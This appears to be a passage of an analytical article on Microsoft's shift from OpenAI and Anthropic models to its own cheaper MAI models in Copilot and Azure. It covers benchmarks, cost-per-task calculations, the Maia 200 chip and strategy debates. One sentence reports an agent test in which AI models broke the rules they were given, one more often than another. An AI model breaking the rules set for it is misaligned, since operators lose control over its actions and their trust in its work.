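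Step 2 is the hardest because a request that looks simple can turn out to be difficult, and a user who gets a poor answer may blame Copilot without knowing that a better model was available. The company doing the routing also saves money whenever it guesses that a cheap model will do.

### The first features to move

In June 2026, Suleyman told Bloomberg that Anthropic was "extremely expensive" and that Microsoft aimed to reduce and ultimately eliminate what it paid, as reported in The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*. Microsoft had just released seven MAI models, including MAI-Thinking-1 and models for images, speech and code.

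Microsoft put its coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, straight into GitHub Copilot. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), the company trained the model to work with Copilot's harness and let individual users select it by name or get it through the default automatic picker. The model gives short answers to simple requests and reasons for longer about hard ones. Microsoft reported a lead of 28.9 percentage points on an instruction-following test, but mcp.directory's *Microsoft MAI Coding Models Explained* notes that the comparison was with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Microsoft released an update, MAI Code 1.1 Flash, before the larger release in November.

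In July, Bloomberg cited one person familiar with Microsoft's strategy as saying that MAI models were handling "tens of thousands of prompts" in Office products such as Excel and Outlook. Those prompts had previously gone to other companies' models. Wheatley (2026) noted in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* that Copilot processes many millions of prompts a week. If the MAI figure was also weekly, which is unclear, MAI models were probably handling no more than one or two per cent of Copilot's prompts.

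Microsoft was also testing MAI-Transcribe-1, which turns speech into text, in Teams and Copilot, and was adding the image generator MAI-Image-2 to Bing and PowerPoint. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) gave two reasons for moving a feature to Microsoft's own models: lower cost and data residency, a customer's requirement that its data stay in a particular place.

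Transcription and image generation are sensible places to start because they are narrow jobs with fairly clear measures of quality, and Microsoft can replace one feature at a time without changing the model behind everything else. But they are also the easiest parts of Copilot to replace, so moving them gives little indication of whether an MAI model could take over agent mode.

### The seven models of November 2026

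Microsoft released another seven models at its Ignite conference on 17 November. The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026) observed that the sales pitch centred on cost per task. Microsoft AI made these claims about three of them:

- **MAI Code 2**, for everyday programming, has 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price.
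- **MAI Code 2 Flash**, for routine programming in large volumes, matches OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price.
- **MAI Cyber 2 Flash**, for finding security flaws, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task.

The others included MAI Image 2.7, the speech model MAI Realtime 1 and MAI Decision 1.1, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026). MAI Decision 1.1 appears to be the kind of fast decision model that Nadella described.

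#### How good is MAI Code 2?

The claims about MAI Code 2 rest on the average of four coding benchmarks. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) breaks down Microsoft's results. The figures are the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2 | 69.0 | +4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6 | 78.7 | +5.9 |
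| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 | −4.0 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1 | 57.5 | −14.4 |
| Average | 63.2 | 65.3 | −2.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 64.1, so MAI Code 2 is close to both rivals on average, and it beats Opus on two tests. Microsoft's models have improved a lot since June, when MAI-Thinking-1 trailed an older Opus by 19 points on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench.

Despite its average, MAI Code 2 was much weaker than Opus on SWE-Atlas, where it completed a quarter fewer tasks. The benchmark includes questions that test how deeply a model understands existing code, according to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*. A model needs that understanding to change an old and complicated system, because a change that works in one file can break something in another.

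FrontierCode is difficult for a different reason. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, its task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the model has to work out what the software's maintainers would want. The benchmark also grades code quality. MAI Code 2 does reasonably well on it, which somewhat supports Microsoft's statement in *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) that the model produces changes maintainers would accept.

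Microsoft says it has not yet tuned the models for fundamental scientific research or for agents that work alone for a very long time, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2*. In a blind comparison of user interfaces, 258 people preferred MAI Code 2's work 64% of the time over that of a rival, which Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* identifies as GPT-6.1 Sol. But MAI Code 2 is particularly strong at interfaces, so the result may not apply to other kinds of programming.

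All these figures come from Microsoft. TrustList found no independent test of MAI Code 2, and Aleinikov noted two days after the launch that Artificial Analysis had not yet listed it. Microsoft's image models have been tested more independently, through public voting on Arena. The company reported that MAI Image 2.6, the version before November's, ranked second there.

### What Microsoft saves

Developers usually charge separate prices for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. The table applies recent list prices to a hypothetical job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000, ignoring discounts for repeated text. The last column gives the average cost per task in Microsoft's own tests. Two of those costs are estimates. The GPT-6.1 Sol cost is based on Microsoft's "about 40%" figure, and the MAI Code 2 cost at the standard price is double the promotional cost.

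| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Invented job | Average task in Microsoft's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1.20 | $6.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.60 | About $0.77 |
| MAI Code 2, standard price | $1 / $5 | $0.30 | About $0.62 |
| MAI Code 2, promotional price | $0.50 / $2.50 | $0.15 | $0.31 |

The Opus price comes from MorphLLM's *Best AI Model for Coding (September 2026)* (2026). The MAI prices and the measured costs for Opus and MAI Code 2 come from Aleinikov. Opus would cost 0.2 × $4 + 0.02 × $20 = $1.20 for the hypothetical job.

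Microsoft's headline figures use a promotional price, which is half the standard price and lasts until 17 May 2027. At the standard price, MAI Code 2 would cost about 80% as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol instead of 40%, and about 10% as much as Opus instead of 5%. A customer might reasonably pay about a quarter more for GPT-6.1 Sol if it made fewer mistakes on difficult code.

The columns differ because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. At the promotional price, MAI Code 2 costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol but 40% as much per task, so it must have used roughly 1.6 times as many tokens as Sol. Opus used about 2.5 times as many as MAI Code 2. These ratios are approximate because discounts for repeated text affect them. The tests also ran at the highest reasoning setting, and Opus would probably look less expensive with less reasoning.

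For this reason, SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task matters more than cost per token. DoiT gives an example from earlier in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had nearly the same list prices, but Artificial Analysis found that its test tasks cost $1.04 each with the OpenAI model and $2.03 with Anthropic's.

#### When it pays to try the cheap model first

Instead of predicting which model can do a job, Copilot could try a cheap one and pass any failures to a stronger one. On average, this costs:

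*cost of the cheap model + chance that it fails × cost of the strong model*

Trying the cheaper model first saves money if its chance of success is greater than its cost divided by the stronger model's cost. At its standard price, MAI Code 2 costs about a tenth as much per task as Opus, so it has to succeed on more than about 10% of tasks. It succeeded on 63% of Microsoft's test tasks. At that rate, trying it first and sending the failures to Opus would cost $0.62 + 0.37 × $6.31, or about $2.95 per task, less than half the cost of sending everything to Opus.

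With GPT-6.1 Sol as the fallback, MAI Code 2 would have to succeed 80% of the time to break even, and it doesn't. Trying it first would cost about $0.90 a task, compared with $0.77 for using GPT-6.1 Sol from the start. These estimates also depend on the software being able to tell when the cheaper model has failed. Programmers can often check code by running tests, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a meeting summary is slightly misleading.

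#### Why Microsoft saves less on OpenAI's models

List prices show what an outside customer would save by switching to MAI Code 2. Microsoft itself doesn't pay OpenAI's list price, since its licence lets it run the models on its own machines. What it saves by switching depends on whose model it replaces:

*saving on an Anthropic model = what Microsoft pays Anthropic − cost of running the MAI model*

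*saving on an OpenAI model = cost of running it − cost of running the MAI model*

As an illustration, if running each model cost 30% of its standard list price, a task would cost Microsoft about 23 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol and 19 cents with MAI Code 2. Switching to MAI Code 2 would then save 4 or 5 cents a task, about a tenth of the apparent 46-cent saving at promotional prices. Replacing Opus could save about $6 a task at Anthropic's full price, though a customer spending $2 billion a year can presumably negotiate a discount.

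This explains why Suleyman singled out Anthropic's bill in June, and why Lamanna's team favours OpenAI's models when they are good enough. Microsoft can reduce its payments to Anthropic by switching to its own MAI models or to OpenAI's, so a smaller bill would not prove that MAI models had improved.

OpenAI's models aren't free for Microsoft to run, because they use chips that could be doing other work. Nadella said in a June interview with the newsletter Stratechery that Microsoft has had to divide scarce computing capacity among its cloud customers, its own applications and its research. 卜, in *微软CEO深度访谈：过度依赖OpenAI曾让公司陷入被动，软件“未死”但传统SaaS已到转折点*, reported that Microsoft had turned down quick revenue from renting chips to new AI labs so that it could use them for its business customers and its own products. A more efficient MAI model would free some of those chips, which could be worth more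 than the electricity it saves.

### The Maia 200 chip

Microsoft can also lower its costs with Maia 200, a chip it designed for inference (running finished models). Aleinikov reported that the chip produces about 1.7 times as many tokens per watt. At that rate, each token needs about 41% less electricity, and a data centre that can't get more power can produce about 70% more text from the same supply.

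Because Microsoft designed the chip, it can also design its models and hardware to work together, as Google does, and pay less to outside chipmakers. It still buys from them, however. Nadella said in September that Microsoft's data centres ran Nvidia and AMD chips alongside its own, according to 林 (2026), in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*.

Maia 200 does little directly for the 2027 goal, because Microsoft trained both of its large base models on Nvidia hardware. The chip may not give MAI models a lasting cost advantage over OpenAI's either, because Microsoft's licence should allow it to run OpenAI's models on Maia too, which could make both cheaper. Maia wouldn't change the cost of Anthropic's models as long as Microsoft pays for them by the token.

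### What Azure sells

Azure customers can buy models from OpenAI and Anthropic through Foundry, along with open-weight models and Microsoft's own. Microsoft therefore sells its competitors' best products next to cheaper ones it wants customers to try. It has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has some reason to want both to do well.

Nadella advised businesses in September to use every model and depend on none. As a test, he suggested replacing the model in a company's AI system and rerunning the company's own evaluations. If the results collapse, the company is locked in. He also compared closed models to Windows and open ones to Linux, and welcomed the pressure that open models put on prices, 林 reported. He argued that if the model makers took all the profit, companies building applications on their models could not survive.

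This is good advice for customers. It is also good business for Microsoft, because someone who switches models inside Foundry is still an Azure customer. Microsoft has less to lose from competition between models than a company that sells only one family of them.

Microsoft doesn't appear to publish each developer's share of Foundry sales, so it is hard to tell which models most customers choose. They have good reasons to choose differently. DoiT found Anthropic's models more dependable for unsupervised work. In one test of agents, Claude Opus 4.8 broke the rules it was given less than half as often as GPT-5.5, and its score fell less when it repeated the tasks. A company that has to pay people to correct errors may save money by buying the more expensive model.

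Other customers want a small model adapted to one job. Microsoft AI quotes two that fine-tuned MAI Code 2 Flash. A telecoms company found that its version beat GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of its 5G network and was 50 times cheaper. A developer of automated-driving software tried its version on cases where fixes from its usual frontier models had needed human rework. The version produced ready-to-use fixes in 44% of those cases, at less than a tenth of the cost. Microsoft chose these examples, and both are narrow tasks for which the customer had its own expertise or data. They show that a specialised model can do better on such tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

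### Does Microsoft need a frontier model?

Suleyman made his remark about deliberately lagging on 7 December 2026, in an on-stage interview with Jeremy Kahn at the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, quoted him describing a lag that already existed, but EconoTimes reported the next day that Microsoft's models *may* trail slightly by design.

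He reasoned that larger training runs keep producing better models, so he sees little point in spending heavily on the experiments and breakthroughs needed to stay ahead. Some of Microsoft's researchers do such work, but it is not their main focus, 财联社 reported. He is giving up on being first but still plans to train ever larger models.

*Dans la course à l'IA, Microsoft ne voit aucun inconvénient* (Claessens, 2026) reported that Nadella would accept a six-month lag if Microsoft's models cost a fraction as much as its competitors' models.

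#### The case for owning one

Microsoft's suppliers are also its competitors. Anthropic sells Claude Cowork, which closely resembles Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, and OpenAI sells to the same businesses as Azure. Either could raise its prices or keep its strongest model for its own products. OpenAI's threat to withdraw its models from Cursor shows that a supplier may withhold its models from a customer once a rival owns it.

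The danger grows as the models improve. Suleyman told Kahn that AI would outperform people at many, if not most, digital knowledge tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. If he is right, a model maker could sell finished work directly to businesses, which would then have less need for the Office programs people now use to do that work.

Good small models also tend to depend on good large ones, because a developer can use the large model to train the small one. Microsoft won't use other companies' models this way, so the quality of its small models may be limited by the best large model it can train itself. Nadella made a related case in the Stratechery interview, where he said he wanted Microsoft to run a learning system in which every customer could have its own "hill-climbing machine". Microsoft can change every part of such a system only if it controls the underlying model.

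These are strong reasons to own a very good model, but weaker reasons to own the best one. Microsoft could still fall back on a model three months behind the best in a dispute, and could still use it to train smaller models. The remaining risk is that the gap grows, or that a few months come to matter much more than they do now.

#### The case for cheap models and a choice of suppliers

Many office tasks don't benefit from extra intelligence beyond a certain point. If two models write an accurate summary of a meeting, the buyer should take the cheaper one. *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) described Microsoft as betting that software teams need affordable, specialised models more than frontier performance on every job. A router can still send the hard jobs to OpenAI or Anthropic, so Microsoft pays for frontier ability only when a task needs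 it, while other companies bear the cost of staying ahead.

Albergotti (2026) offers some outside support for this view, arguing in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Lamanna wants Microsoft to be "the Costco of AI", after the American warehouse chain, selling to everyone at low prices instead of to the best programmers and researchers at high prices.

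Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, found Nadella's reasoning strong but pointed out that it is also convenient for Microsoft, which sells Copilot and doesn't have the best models. Microsoft's own experience is a better objection. In 2025 it had models that were free to run and probably good enough for most requests, but customers complained about the results on difficult ones, and Microsoft ended up paying Anthropic to fix the problem. People may judge an assistant by the tasks it gets wrong, even if those are a small share of their requests.

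#### The case for relying on OpenAI

OpenAI's models have caught up with Anthropic's at Office work, and Microsoft already has a licence to use them. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so any business that MAI models take from OpenAI reduces the value of that stake. By the calculations above, replacing GPT-6.1 Sol with MAI Code 2 might save only a few cents a task.

Investors didn't seem to think a better in-house model changed much. When Suleyman's claim that MAI-Base-2 beat an OpenAI model became public in October, the market "barely flinched", Ehsan wrote. That is weak evidence, because many things affect a single day's share price and the model wasn't yet for sale.

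The weakness of this plan is that OpenAI won't always be ahead at what Microsoft needs. In 2025 OpenAI was behind at Excel and PowerPoint, and Microsoft had to pay Anthropic because it had no model of its own that could take over. A strong MAI model could have given it another option.

For the next few years, Microsoft can combine these approaches, as it already does in Copilot. It can run OpenAI's models where they are good enough, move routine work to MAI and pay Anthropic for what neither does well. A deliberate lag does Microsoft little harm under those conditions. It would do much more harm if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped selling their best models to everyone, because Microsoft would then have to close the gap itself.
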